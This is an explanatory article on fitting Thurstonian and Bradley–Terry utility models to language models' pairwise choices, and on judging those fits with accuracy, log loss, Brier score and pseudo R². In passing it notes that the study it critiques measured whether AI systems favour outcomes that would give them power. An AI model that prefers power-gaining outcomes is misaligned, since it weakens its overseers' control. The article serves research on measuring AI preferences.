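# Measuring how well a utility model fits choices, and how uncertain its estimates are

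## How a utility model is fitted to choices

A utility model assigns a number, called a utility, to each item on a list to predict which of two items someone will choose. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published one standard version in 1927, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published another in 1952. Sports analysts use such models to rank tennis players, and acousticians use them to rate sounds by loudness or distortion. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) concerns the use in acoustics.

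Researchers now fit the same models to the choices of AI systems. They ask a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which of two states of the world it would prefer, repeat this for thousands of pairs, and look for utilities that reproduce the answers. The main study of this kind is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). *Utility Engineering* concluded that the preferences of large language models are coherent enough for a utility function to describe them, and more so in larger models. It also estimated how steeply a system discounts future money, using separate choices between $1,000 now and smaller or larger sums later. It used the fitted utilities to work out how many lives in one country a system would trade for lives in another, and whether the system favours outcomes that would give it power. Any errors in the fitted utilities would carry over to these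 last two results.

### The question and its answers

An outcome in this work is a short sentence describing a state of the world, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" or "You become a fry cook at McDonald's". The question presents two outcomes as options A and B, asks which implied state of the world the system would prefer, and requires a one-letter reply. This format is called a forced choice because the system cannot answer "neither" or "I don't mind".

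A single reply carries little information because a language model draws each next word at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. Mazeika and colleagues left it at its default of 1.0, where a model can answer the same question with A nine times and B the tenth. They therefore asked about each pair of outcomes 20 times, ten times in each order. An outcome's choice frequency against the other is the share of those 20 answers that choose it, so it can only change in steps of five percentage points.

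The options are shown in both orders because some systems favor one letter. A system that always answers "A" then has a choice frequency of 50%, which the fit treats as indifference.

Other studies collect answers differently. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) labels the options with two random letters, uses several wordings of the question and both orders of the options, and discards replies that name neither option. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reads the probabilities of the two possible answers directly from the network's output instead of sampling replies. This removes sampling noise but requires access to those probabilities.

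### From utilities to choice probabilities

A system's answers vary, and the amount of variation helps indicate how much two outcomes differ in utility. If the system chooses a kayak over a horse in 19 answers out of 20, the difference in utility is presumably larger than if it chooses the kayak in 11. A ranking of the outcomes would be enough if the system always made the same choice and never contradicted itself.

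Random utility models use this by treating the utility of an outcome as a random quantity with a fixed centre. Each time the question comes up, the model draws a new utility for each outcome and chooses the outcome with the higher draw. This is a compact way to turn a list of numbers into a choice probability for every pair, and using it doesn't require believing that anything similar happens inside a neural network.

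In the Thurstonian model, which Mazeika and colleagues use, the draws are normal (bell-shaped). Outcome $x$ has a mean utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, its choice spread. If the draws for $x$ and $y$ are independent, their difference is also normal, with mean $\mu_x-\mu_y$ and variance $\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2$. The system chooses $x$ when the difference is above zero, which happens with probability

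$$P(x \text{ over } y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

Suppose the kayak has a mean utility of 0.9 and a choice spread of 0.36, and the horse has a mean utility of 0.3 and a choice spread of 0.64. The means differ by 0.6, the spreads add up to 1, and $\Phi(0.6)$ is about 0.73. The utility model therefore predicts that the kayak is chosen in about 73% of answers, or between 14 and 15 out of 20. If both spreads were four times as large and the means stayed the same, the denominator would double and the prediction would fall to $\Phi(0.3)$, about 62%.

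So the choice spread describes how erratic the choices are. It is easy to misread as an error bar on the mean utility, and it isn't one. If the researchers put each question 2,000 times instead of 20, they would know the means much better, while the spreads would stay about where they are. (The error bar proper is the standard error, which needs a separate calculation.)

The Bradley–Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one, so the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is $1/(1+e^{-(u_x-u_y)})$, where $u_x$ and $u_y$ are the utilities of $x$ and $y$. Each outcome has one parameter, its utility, and no separate spread. Much of the statistical theory of paired comparisons concerns this model, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys that theory.

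Both models rule out cycles. If the kayak beats the horse more than half the time, and the horse beats a cloud storage account more than half the time, then the kayak's mean is above the storage account's, so the kayak must also beat the storage account more than half the time. Fang and colleagues point out that no single list of utilities fits preferences that form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. How much this matters for language models is an empirical question. The title of *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* suggests that a single ordering predicts their choices less well than several do.

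### Finding the best-fitting numbers

The formula runs from utilities to probabilities. Fitting runs the other way, and the usual tool is the likelihood: the probability that a given set of utilities would have produced exactly the answers that came in. Let $n_{xy}$ be the number of answers on a pair, $k_{xy}$ the number that chose $x$, and $p_{xy}$ the probability that the utility model gives to $x$. If the answers are independent, the likelihood is a product over all the pairs in the data:

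$$L=\prod_{(x,y)} p_{xy}^{\,k_{xy}}\,(1-p_{xy})^{\,n_{xy}-k_{xy}}$$

In practice one works with its logarithm, which is a sum:

$$\log L=\sum_{(x,y)}\left[k_{xy}\log p_{xy}+(n_{xy}-k_{xy})\log(1-p_{xy})\right]$$

Maximising the likelihood involves finding the means and spreads that make this sum as large as possible. If the kayak won 15 of 20 answers for a single pair, a prediction of 75% gives the highest possible log-likelihood, −11.2. The 73% from the example above gives −11.3, only slightly lower. A prediction of 50% gives −13.9, and a prediction of 95% gives −15.7. A prediction that favours the right outcome but is too extreme can thus fit worse than a prediction of 50%.

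With only one pair, the fit could match the 75% exactly. But the kayak's mean utility also affects the prediction for every other pair that includes a kayak, and a value that fits one pair may not fit another. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a Stanford course text, shows how a Bradley–Terry fit reaches a compromise. For each comparison, the fitting algorithm subtracts the predicted probability from the observed result. It raises an item's utility if these differences add up to a positive number, which means the item won more often than predicted, and lowers it if the sum is negative. It stops when the differences sum to zero for every item, so that each item's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The Thurstonian fit uses the same differences, with weights that depend on the spreads, and adjusts the spreads as well.

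Mazeika and colleagues say they fit their model by updating its parameters until predicted and observed probabilities roughly agree. This is the same as maximum likelihood if cross-entropy measures the gap between the two and every pair has the same number of answers.

Some data give no finite estimate. For example, one outcome in *Utility Engineering* is an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. If it lost every time it was compared with another outcome, lowering its utility would always improve the fit slightly, so its estimate would fall towards minus infinity. Fang and colleagues give the general condition for finite estimates in the Bradley–Terry model: however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. A weaker requirement is that a chain of comparisons connects every item to every other. Without one, the data can't determine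 the distance between the unconnected groups. The common remedy for infinite estimates is to penalize large positive or negative utilities. This gives the asteroid a finite utility, but its value depends partly on the penalty.

### The zero and the unit are arbitrary

The formula contains only differences between means, divided by a measure of spread. Add a constant $a$ to every mean, and it drops out of the difference. Multiply every mean and every $\sigma$ by the same positive factor $c$ (which multiplies the choice spreads by $c^2$), and the factor cancels:

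$$\frac{(c\mu_x+a)-(c\mu_y+a)}{\sqrt{c^2\sigma_x^2+c^2\sigma_y^2}}=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

With $c=10$ and $a=50$, the kayak's mean goes from 0.9 to 59 and the horse's from 0.3 to 53. The prediction for this pair is still 73%, and the predictions for all other pairs are also unchanged, so no amount of data could distinguish the two versions.

Temperature scales work the same way. Calling 20 degrees Celsius twice as hot as 10 makes no sense, because the ratio changes in Fahrenheit. Likewise, the kayak's 0.9 is three times the horse's 0.3 only because of where the zero was placed. Changing the scale preserves the order of the means and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. If the kayak is twice as far above the horse as the horse is above a third option, that stays true on any such scale.

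Anyone who reports utilities therefore has to choose a zero and a unit. Fang and colleagues list two common ways to set the zero, which are making all the utilities sum to zero and setting one reference item at zero. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* sets the unit by fixing every $\sigma$ at 1, which also removes the separate spreads from the model. When two items differ by one unit, the model then always predicts that the higher-utility item is chosen about 76% of the time.

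Mazeika and colleagues write that a utility function is "unique up to monotonic transformations", meaning that any relabelling that keeps the order is equally good. This is true when only a ranking is available, but the Thurstonian fit also uses choice frequencies, which constrain the numbers much more tightly. Cubing all the means, for example, would preserve the ranking but change the predicted probabilities and worsen the fit. The extra information about distances makes calculations such as exchange rates possible. However, it depends on the assumption of normal draws, and a different distribution would stretch some gaps and shrink others.

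Separate fits also have separate zeros and units, so a utility of 0.9 for one AI system and 0.5 for another can't be compared until someone puts them on a common scale. Even then, comparison is difficult because the question doesn't specify what the world is otherwise like, a limitation Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge. A system that assumes cancer already has a cure may assign little value to the news that cancer has been cured.

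### The data in Utility Engineering

The main experiments use 500 outcomes, which form 124,750 possible pairs. Collecting 20 answers on each pair would take about 2.5 million questions per AI system. Mazeika and colleagues instead queried 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the total, for roughly 179,000 answers. Each outcome appears in about 36 of these pairs on average. From these data they estimate a mean and a variance for each outcome, or 1,000 parameters, two of which are set by the arbitrary choice of zero and unit. This gives about nine pairs per parameter. The 20 answers on each pair help to measure that pair's choice frequency but add no new comparisons.

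A shorter list makes it practical to ask about every pair. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) fits the same Thurstonian model to 144 scenarios, using ten answers for each of all 10,296 pairs.

Mazeika and colleagues chose their 8,965 pairs in rounds. They started with a random set in which each outcome was compared with two others, and fitted a rough utility model to the AI system's choices. In each later round, they drew up to 500 unqueried pairs that met two conditions: the two fitted means were close together (the closest 10%), and both outcomes had had few comparisons so far (the lowest 20%). If too few pairs qualified, they loosened the limits or added random pairs. They then put the new pairs to the AI system and refitted the model.

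Close pairs are preferable because lopsided ones provide little information. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information in one answer is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.01 for a pair that goes one way 99% of the time. An answer on the even pair therefore provides about 25 times as much information. Mazeika and colleagues report that, for the same number of queries, choosing pairs with their adaptive method gives higher accuracy than choosing them at random.

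Because earlier answers guide the choice of pairs, the pairs used for fitting contain far more close calls than the full list of 124,750, and performance on them is a poor guide to performance on a typical pair. The parameters have also already been adjusted to these pairs. For testing, Mazeika and colleagues use randomly drawn pairs that they hold out of the fit. Choosing pairs this way also creates a problem for the error bars. Fang and colleagues note that the standard theory assumes that the choice of which items to compare doesn't depend on their utilities, but here it does, through the earlier answers.

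The most capable AI systems in the study, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and xAI's Grok 2, date from 2024, so their particular utilities shouldn't be taken to describe current systems. The method is still in use. For example, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits the same kind of model 28 times and checks each fit on held-out pairs before going further.

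An optimiser will return 1,000 utilities for almost any set of answers, including random ones, so two things should be checked before anyone uses them. The first is whether the utility model predicts choices it was not fitted to. The second is whether the answers determine the utilities precisely enough that a second round of the same questions would give nearly the same utilities, exchange rates and power-seeking scores. Discount rates need the same two checks, but they come from a separate curve fitted directly to choices between money now and money later.

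## The percentage of held-out choices predicted correctly

The usual first check on a utility model is its accuracy, the percentage of held-out pairs in which it gives the higher utility to the outcome the AI system chose more often. Accuracy is easy to compute and understand, but it also depends on which pairs are in the test and how consistently the AI system answers. A utility model that scores 85% in one study can therefore be better than one that scores 92% in another.

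### How to compute accuracy

Mazeika and colleagues put each held-out pair through four steps:

1. Work out the choice frequency from the AI system's 20 answers.
2. Turn the choice frequency into a majority label, which is the outcome that won more than half of the answers. A split of 20–0 and a split of 11–9 give the same label.
3. Compare the two fitted mean utilities. The utility model predicts the outcome with the higher mean.
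4. Count the pair as correct if the prediction matches the majority label.

Accuracy is the number of correct pairs divided by the number of pairs. In symbols, if $f_{xy}$ is the choice frequency of $x$ against $y$ and there are $n$ held-out pairs,

$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)}\mathbf{1}\left[(\mu_x-\mu_y)(f_{xy}-0.5)>0\right]$$

The bracket counts as 1 when the two differences have the same sign and 0 otherwise. The choice spreads don't appear in this formula because, in the Thurstonian model, the predicted probability of $x$ is above 50% exactly when $x$ has the higher mean. Accuracy therefore tests only the order of the 500 means, out of the 1,000 parameters that Mazeika and colleagues fit.

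Here is an invented example with four held-out pairs:

| Held-out pair | Answers | Majority label | Fitted means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York apartment or kayak | 20–0 | Apartment | 2.1 and 0.9 | Correct |
| Kayak or horse | 15–5 | Kayak | 0.9 and 0.3 | Correct |
| Horse or cloud storage | 9–11 | Cloud storage | 0.3 and 0.2 | Wrong |
| Cloud storage or $10 | 10–10 | None | 0.2 and −0.1 | Tie |

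The accuracy is 67% if the researchers drop the tied pair, 62.5% if they count it as half correct, and 50% if they count it as an error. Ties are common when a system is close to indifferent, and a system that always answers "A" when it has no preference produces a tie on every such pair. Researchers who report accuracy should therefore state how they treated ties.

### GPT-4o compared with random answers

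For GPT-4o, the accuracy is 92.0%. To put this in context, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the same kind of utility model to a simulated system that answers "A" or "B" with equal probability. They report three measures for both:

| Measure | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Average confidence | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Probability of a cycle (base-10 logarithm) | −1.61 | −0.484 |

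The 50.3% is what one would expect if the answers are coin flips. The held-out answers then have no connection to the answers used in the fit, so no utility model can predict more than about half of them. This baseline is a low bar, because any real regularity in the choices would raise the percentage above it.

Average confidence is the share of answers that went to the more popular outcome of each pair, averaged over all pairs. Its lowest possible value is 50%, but random answers score well above that because 20 coin flips rarely split evenly. They land 10–10 only 17.6% of the time, and in all other cases one side is ahead by chance. The expected share of the leading side is

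$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\binom{20}{10}\frac{1}{2^{20}}\approx 0.588$$

or 58.8%, almost exactly the 58.7% in the table. So a system with no preferences at all would have an average confidence of nearly 59%, and GPT-4o's 90.3% should be compared with that figure instead of 50%. With 100 answers per pair, the figure for coin flips would fall to 54%.

The last row gives the chance that three randomly chosen outcomes form a cycle. Converted from logarithms, it is about 2.5% for GPT-4o and 33% for random answers. Mazeika and colleagues write that the probability drops below 1% for the largest systems, but GPT-4o's figure doesn't support this. Coin flips should produce cycles 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible results of three comparisons are cycles. The treatment of ties may explain why the reported 33% is higher.

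50% is not the right baseline for every dataset. *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights into the performance of choice models* (Muñoz, Hess and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dataset in which 95% of people choose the same option. Predicting that option for everyone is 95% accurate but gives no insight into anyone's preferences. *Postestimation Uncertainty in Limited Dependent Variable Models* (Herron, 1999) discusses a correction that divides the improvement over the baseline by the largest improvement possible. For GPT-4o this gives (92.0 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 0.84, so the utility model makes 84% fewer errors than guessing would.

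The order of the options can also provide a baseline. If a system picks the first option in 65% of its answers, a rule that always predicts the first option will be right on 65% of single answers. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) uses a baseline based only on presentation order when it fits a choice model to language models' choices between ways of running a simulated hospital department. Mazeika and colleagues don't need such a baseline for their majority labels, because each outcome is listed first in half of the answers.

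### A 51% prediction counts the same as a 99% one

The economist Kenneth Train objected to this kind of measure in his 2009 textbook on choice modelling. According to Muñoz and colleagues, he considered a model that gives one person a 99% probability of choosing an option and another person 51%. A count of correct predictions treats the two cases the same, although the second prediction is barely better than a guess.

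Choice modellers call this measure the hit rate. According to Muñoz and colleagues, choice modellers often criticise it for assuming that people always choose the option with the highest probability. Many improvements to a utility model also leave the hit rate unchanged. For example, if an AI system chooses an outcome in 18 out of 20 answers, the hit rate is the same whether the model gave that outcome a probability of 55% or 90%.

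This is a serious gap because researchers use utilities to calculate exchange rates and power-seeking scores, which depend on the distances between outcomes. Cubing GPT-4o's fitted means would change those distances but leave its accuracy at 92.0%. The numbers behind an exchange rate can therefore be wrong even when accuracy is high and every outcome is in the correct order.

Herron argues that researchers shouldn't report the percentage correctly predicted, because doing so treats a best guess as knowledge. He proposes reporting an expected percentage instead, which is the average probability that the model gave to what happened. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 60%, 60% and 80% to three events, and only the second and third occur. Two of the three predictions are correct, or 67%, but the expected percentage is the average of 40%, 60% and 80%, or 60%. Herron recalculated results from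 a study of which members of the US House of Representatives cosponsored a spending bill. For the simplest of the study's five models, the percentage correctly predicted was 82.7%, while the expected percentage was 77.6%, with a 95% interval from 75.5% to 79.1%.

Herron's measure accounts for how sure each prediction was, but it rewards overconfidence. If an AI system chooses the kayak in 70% of answers, a prediction of 70% scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average. A prediction of 100% scores 0.70, even though the probability is wrong. Log loss doesn't have this flaw, and choice modellers often report a score of that type alongside the hit rate, as *A Multinomial Probit Model for Asymmetric Choice Responses* (2026) does.

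### The choice of pairs can move accuracy by 20 points

Nearly any utility model will correctly predict that an AI system prefers a kayak to an asteroid impact. Predicting its choice between a kayak and a horse is harder. Suppose that a utility model is right on 99% of pairs with a wide gap in utility and on 60% of pairs with a narrow gap. If 80% of the test pairs have wide gaps, the accuracy is

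$$0.8\times 99\%+0.2\times 60\%=91.2\%$$

If only 20% of them do, the accuracy is

$$0.2\times 99\%+0.8\times 60\%=67.8\%$$

The utilities are the same in both tests, and so is the AI system.

The mix of easy and close choices in the test depends on two decisions. The first is which outcomes go on the list. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately chose a varied list that includes both global catastrophes and small gifts, so a random pair will often have a wide gap in utility. A list of 500 similar job offers would give a lower accuracy even if the AI system were just as coherent. The second decision is how researchers draw pairs from the list. Mazeika and colleagues test on random pairs, so their 92.0% is a better measure of accuracy on typical pairs from their list than on close calls.

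*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* takes the opposite approach in its behavioural experiments, pairing an outcome from the top third of a system's ranking with one from the bottom third. This suits experiments that need a clear difference in utility, but accuracy would be much higher on such pairs than on random ones. The paper requires an accuracy above 0.85 on held-out pairs before proceeding to these experiments. A fixed threshold like this is harder to meet for a list of similar outcomes than for a varied one.

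An easy remedy is to report accuracy separately for pairs with narrow, medium and wide utility gaps. Readers can then see whether the errors are confined to pairs that hardly differ, and work out the overall accuracy for a different mix of pairs. The groups should be based on the fitted utilities, because grouping by observed choice frequencies would put many pairs in the wrong group by chance.

### Some of the labels are wrong

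Accuracy is measured against the majority of 20 answers, but that majority is itself an estimate. Suppose that an AI system has a 55% probability of choosing the kayak over the horse each time. In about 25% of sets of 20 answers, the majority will favor the horse, and a utility model that correctly ranks the kayak higher will be marked wrong. In about 16% of sets, the two will tie.

The table gives the same calculation for other probabilities. The last column shows the accuracy, with ties dropped, of a utility model that orders every pair correctly.

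| Probability of choosing the preferred outcome | Majority for the preferred outcome | Tie | Majority for the other outcome | Highest achievable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59.1% | 15.9% | 24.9% | 70.3% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 11.7% | 12.8% | 85.6% |
| 70% | 95.2% | 3.1% | 1.7% | 98.2% |
| 80% | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

So the problem is confined to close pairs, where it is severe. Collecting more answers reduces it slowly; at a probability of 55%, the majority of 100 answers would still favour the wrong outcome about 13% of the time. For the same reason, reported accuracies will tend to be slightly lower in studies that use ten answers per question than in studies that use 20.

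Researchers who survey people have the same difficulty, and some measure it by asking a question twice. *Keep it green, simple and socially fair* (2021), a study of how Dutch households want to trade electricity with each other, gave its respondents the same choice twice during the survey, and 81.1% of them gave the same answer both times. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 70.27% of the answers to the test questions. If the repeated answers are independent, even a perfect model of these respondents could have predicted only between 81% and 90% of their answers, so 70.27% should be compared with that range rather than with 100%.

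The same check would work for AI systems. After collecting 20 answers on each held-out pair, researchers can collect another 20 and see how often the majority answer stays the same. If it stays the same in 93% of pairs, ignoring ties, the best achievable accuracy is between 93% and about 96%, so a utility model that scores 92% has little room for improvement.

### Decisive systems get higher scores

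Close pairs lower the achievable accuracy, and some AI systems have many more of them than others. Suppose two systems both follow a utility function exactly and rank all outcomes in the same order, but in an average pair the first chooses its preferred outcome 90% of the time and the second only 65%. If the mean utilities follow a bell curve, all choice spreads are equal, each pair gets 20 answers, and ties are dropped, a utility model with the correct order will be about 98% accurate for the first system and about 87% accurate for the second. The 11-point difference comes entirely from noise in the majority labels.

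This complicates the finding in *Utility Engineering* that larger systems have more coherent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues measure capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Accuracy rises with MMLU scores (a correlation of 75.6%), but so does average confidence (87.3%). Some of the increase in accuracy must therefore come from systems giving the same answer more reliably. The fall in the number of cycles is hard to interpret for the same reason, since noisy majority labels create cycles even when the underlying preferences have none.

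But decisiveness doesn't guarantee high accuracy. If a system never varied its answers but its choices among three outcomes formed a cycle, its average confidence would be 100%, yet no utility model could predict more than two of those three choices correctly. So the rise in accuracy is still evidence that the larger systems' firm choices mostly fit a single order. The evidence would be stronger if each system's accuracy were reported alongside the highest accuracy its consistency allows. GPT-4o's average confidence of 90.3% is close to that of the decisive system described earlier, so its accuracy of 92.0% is perhaps six percentage points below what a perfect utility model would achieve. Errors in the fitted utilities could explain that gap, as could choices that no single utility function can reproduce.

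It also helps to measure decisiveness separately. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* gives each system a decisiveness score from 0 to 1, where 0 means the system is ambivalent and 1 means it always chooses the outcome with the higher utility. Comparing the accuracy of systems with similar decisiveness then reduces the risk of confusing the two properties.

### Why researchers use accuracy anyway

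Despite these problems, accuracy is worth reporting because readers with no statistical training can understand it, unlike an average negative logarithm. They can understand, for example, that a utility model correctly predicted 92 out of 100 choices.

Accuracy also fits the claim that Mazeika and colleagues want to test, because it measures how well one ordering of outcomes accounts for an AI system's choices. It doesn't depend on whether the draws in the Thurstonian model are normal or the fitted probabilities are too extreme. If the probabilities were badly off but the order was right, a likelihood-based score would be poor even though the claim about ordering still held.

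Mazeika and colleagues also argue that random choices would be extremely unlikely to produce a good fit, because a large set of them would contain many cycles. Their simulated baseline supports this. With 500 outcomes and thousands of comparisons, an accuracy of 92.0% rules out that GPT-4o's choices are noise, but it doesn't show what produced the order in them.

*Comparing hundreds of machine learning classifiers and discrete choice models* (2021) tests methods for predicting how people travel. It uses accuracy because many machine-learning methods output a choice without a probability, so likelihood-based scores can't be computed for them. It also describes accuracy as potentially the only measure that is widely comparable across datasets. The lack of probabilities is a sound reason to use accuracy, but it doesn't apply to a Thurstonian model, which always gives them. The claim about comparability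 is doubtful for pairwise choices, because the mix of pairs and the noise in the labels can change accuracy substantially.

### Putting an interval on accuracy

Suppose that a utility model gets 92% of 1,000 held-out pairs right. The textbook standard error of a percentage is

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.92\times 0.08}{1000}}\approx 0.0086$$

or 0.86 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from 90.3% to 93.7%. This formula assumes that the pairs are independent of each other. They aren't, because pairs share outcomes. If the fit has put the kayak's mean utility too high, the utility model may get several of the kayak's pairs wrong at once, so 1,000 pairs contain less information than 1,000 separate tests would.

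A corrected formula adds a term for each two held-out pairs that have an outcome in common. Let $r_i$ be $1-A$ if the prediction for pair $i$ is correct and $-A$ if it is wrong. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(A)\approx\frac{1}{n^2}\left[\sum_i r_i^2+\sum_{i\neq j,\ \text{shared outcome}} r_i r_j\right]$$

The first sum alone gives the textbook result. The second is positive when errors cluster around particular outcomes.

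The size of the correction depends on the number of test pairs each outcome appears in, $m$. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two pairs that share an outcome, the variance grows by a factor of about $1+2(m-1)\rho$. With 1,000 test pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, each outcome appears in four pairs on average, and a correlation of 0.1 would widen the interval only slightly, to between 89.9% and 94.1%. If the 1,000 pairs came from only 100 outcomes, each outcome would appear in 20 pairs on average, and the same correlation would widen the interval to between 88.3% and 95.7%, more than twice the width of the textbook interval.

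Another approach is to resample outcomes, a form of the bootstrap. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* does this for its decisiveness score, drawing 1,000 new lists of outcomes at random from the original list, with repeats allowed, and refitting the utilities each time. The same procedure works for accuracy, as long as held-out pairs never enter the refits. It tends to overstate uncertainty. If the pairs are independent, the interval is about 1.7 times too wide, because a pair drops out of the calculation whenever either of its outcomes does. When comparing two AI systems, researchers should use the same resampled lists for both, as that paper does, and compute the interval for the difference between the systems' scores.

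Mazeika and colleagues report 92.0% for GPT-4o without an interval. No plausible interval would include the 50.3% scored by random answers, so GPT-4o's result is clearly above chance. But if another system scored 90% on the same list, we would need an interval on the difference to tell whether the gap is real.

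## Log loss, pseudo R-squared and calibration

Suppose an AI system chooses a kayak over a horse in 55% of its answers, and a New York apartment over $10 in 95%. Model A, a utility model fitted to other pairs, predicts exactly these percentages. Model B predicts 95% for the kayak and 55% for the apartment. In each pair, both models favour the outcome the system chooses more often, so both have an accuracy of 100%. But anyone who relied on model B would conclude that the system strongly prefers a kayak to a horse, when it is close to indifferent.

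Likelihood-based measures separate the two models because they use the predicted probabilities themselves, and not just which side of 50% they fall on.

### Log loss

For a single answer, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the utility model gave to the outcome the system chose. A choice that the model gave 95% costs 0.05, and a choice that it gave 5% costs 3.00. (All logarithms here are natural.) If the system chooses $x$ with frequency $f$ and the model predicts $q$, the average loss on the pair is

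$$-f\log q-(1-f)\log(1-q)$$

Log loss is the negative log-likelihood divided by the number of answers. The kayak that won 15 of 20 answers had a maximum log-likelihood of −11.2, which gives a log loss of 0.56.

Model A's loss is 0.688 on the kayak and 0.199 on the apartment, so its log loss, the average of the two, is 0.443. Model B's losses are 1.376 and 0.608, for a log loss of 0.992. Most of model B's loss comes from the 45% of answers in which the system chose the horse, a choice to which model B had given a probability of only 5%.

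A model that predicts 50% for every pair has a log loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693, whatever the system chooses. Model B has a higher log loss than this, despite its perfect accuracy.

### The true probability gives the lowest expected loss

Let $p$ be the true probability that the system chooses $x$, and $q$ the prediction. The expected loss is $L(q)=-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$, and its slope is

$$\frac{dL}{dq}=-\frac{p}{q}+\frac{1-p}{1-q}=\frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}$$

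The denominator is positive for any $q$ between 0 and 1, so the slope is negative when $q$ is below $p$ and positive when $q$ is above it. The loss therefore has its only minimum at $q=p$.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a score with this property strictly proper. Under such a score, a forecaster can't improve the expected result by exaggerating or by being too cautious.

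Some natural-looking scores lack the property. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, gives the example of absolute loss, the distance between the prediction and what happened (1 or 0). Its expected value is $p+q(1-2p)$, a straight line in $q$. If $p$ is 55%, the line slopes downwards and the best prediction is 100%. The expected percentage that Herron proposed as a replacement for accuracy is 1 minus absolute loss, so it rewards overconfidence too.

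### The Brier score

The Brier score uses the squared distance instead. Its expected value on one pair is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

The first term doesn't depend on the prediction, and the second is zero only when $q=p$, so the Brier score is strictly proper too.

| | Kayak over horse | Apartment over $10 | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice frequency | 55% | 95% | | | |
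| Model A | 55% | 95% | 100% | 0.443 | 0.148 |
| Model B | 95% | 55% | 100% | 0.992 | 0.308 |
| Coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.25 |

Published Brier scores follow two conventions. *RCProb* (2026), which extracts probabilistic rules from machine-learning classifiers, adds up the squared errors for every possible result. With two possible results, this gives twice the figures in the table. Readers can identify a study's convention from its score for always predicting 50%, which is 0.25 under the table's convention and 0.5 under *RCProb*'s.

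Both scores are widely used. Among public forecasting platforms, Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses a logarithmic one, according to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). The two scores usually rank two utility models in the same order, but they treat predictions close to 0% or 100% differently.

### McFadden's pseudo R²

The economist Daniel McFadden proposed in 1974 to compare a choice model's log-likelihood with that of a baseline model:

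$$R^2_M=1-\frac{\log L}{\log L_0}$$

With a coin flip as the baseline, pseudo R-squared is 1 minus the ratio of the model's log loss to the coin flip's, which is 0.693. It is $1-0.443/0.693=0.36$ for model A and −0.43 for model B.

*Model Fit and Goodness-of-Fit Statistics*, part of the documentation for the statistics program SAS, gives the range of the index as 0 to 1. That holds on the data used for a maximum-likelihood fit, because the baseline is one of the models the fit can choose, so the fitted model does at least as well. On held-out pairs the index can be negative, which is a clear warning that the model predicts them worse than the baseline does.

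The upper end of the range is more likely to mislead. A model reaches 1 only if its log loss is zero, which means giving a probability of 100% to every choice the system makes. This is impossible if the system sometimes answers the same question differently. Model A's probabilities are exactly right, yet its pseudo R² is only 0.36. If a system chose its preferred outcome 70% of the time in every pair, a perfect model would have a pseudo R² of 0.12, which someone used to the R² of linear regression would take for a failure. At 90%, a perfect model would have a pseudo R² of 0.53.

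Pseudo R² also depends on the baseline. Tardiff showed in *Note on Goodness-of-Fit Statistics for Probit and Logit Models* (1976) that the lowest value of the index depends on the share of people choosing each option, so values from different samples aren't comparable. If 95% of people choose the same option, predicting 95% for everyone gives a pseudo R² of 0.71 relative to a coin flip, about twice model A's. SAS's version accounts for this by including an intercept in the baseline. In a forced choice, the intercept would represent a tendency to pick whichever option comes first. Asking in both orders cancels this tendency, so a coin flip is a fair baseline for the choice frequencies in *Utility Engineering*.

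### The noise floor

Since the best achievable log loss is not zero, it helps to know what it is. The expected loss on a pair splits into two parts:

$$L(q)=\underbrace{-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)}_{\text{noise floor}}+\underbrace{p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}}_{\text{error in the prediction}}$$

The first part is the entropy of the system's choices, a noise floor that no utility model can reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) gives the corresponding decomposition of the Brier score, where the noise floor is $p(1-p)$ in the convention of the table above. Model A's log loss of 0.443 is entirely noise floor. Model B's log loss is the same 0.443 plus 0.549 from its errors.

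A score can then run from 0 for a coin to 1 for a perfect model:

$$\text{rescaled score}=\frac{\log 2-\text{log loss}}{\log 2-\text{noise floor}}$$

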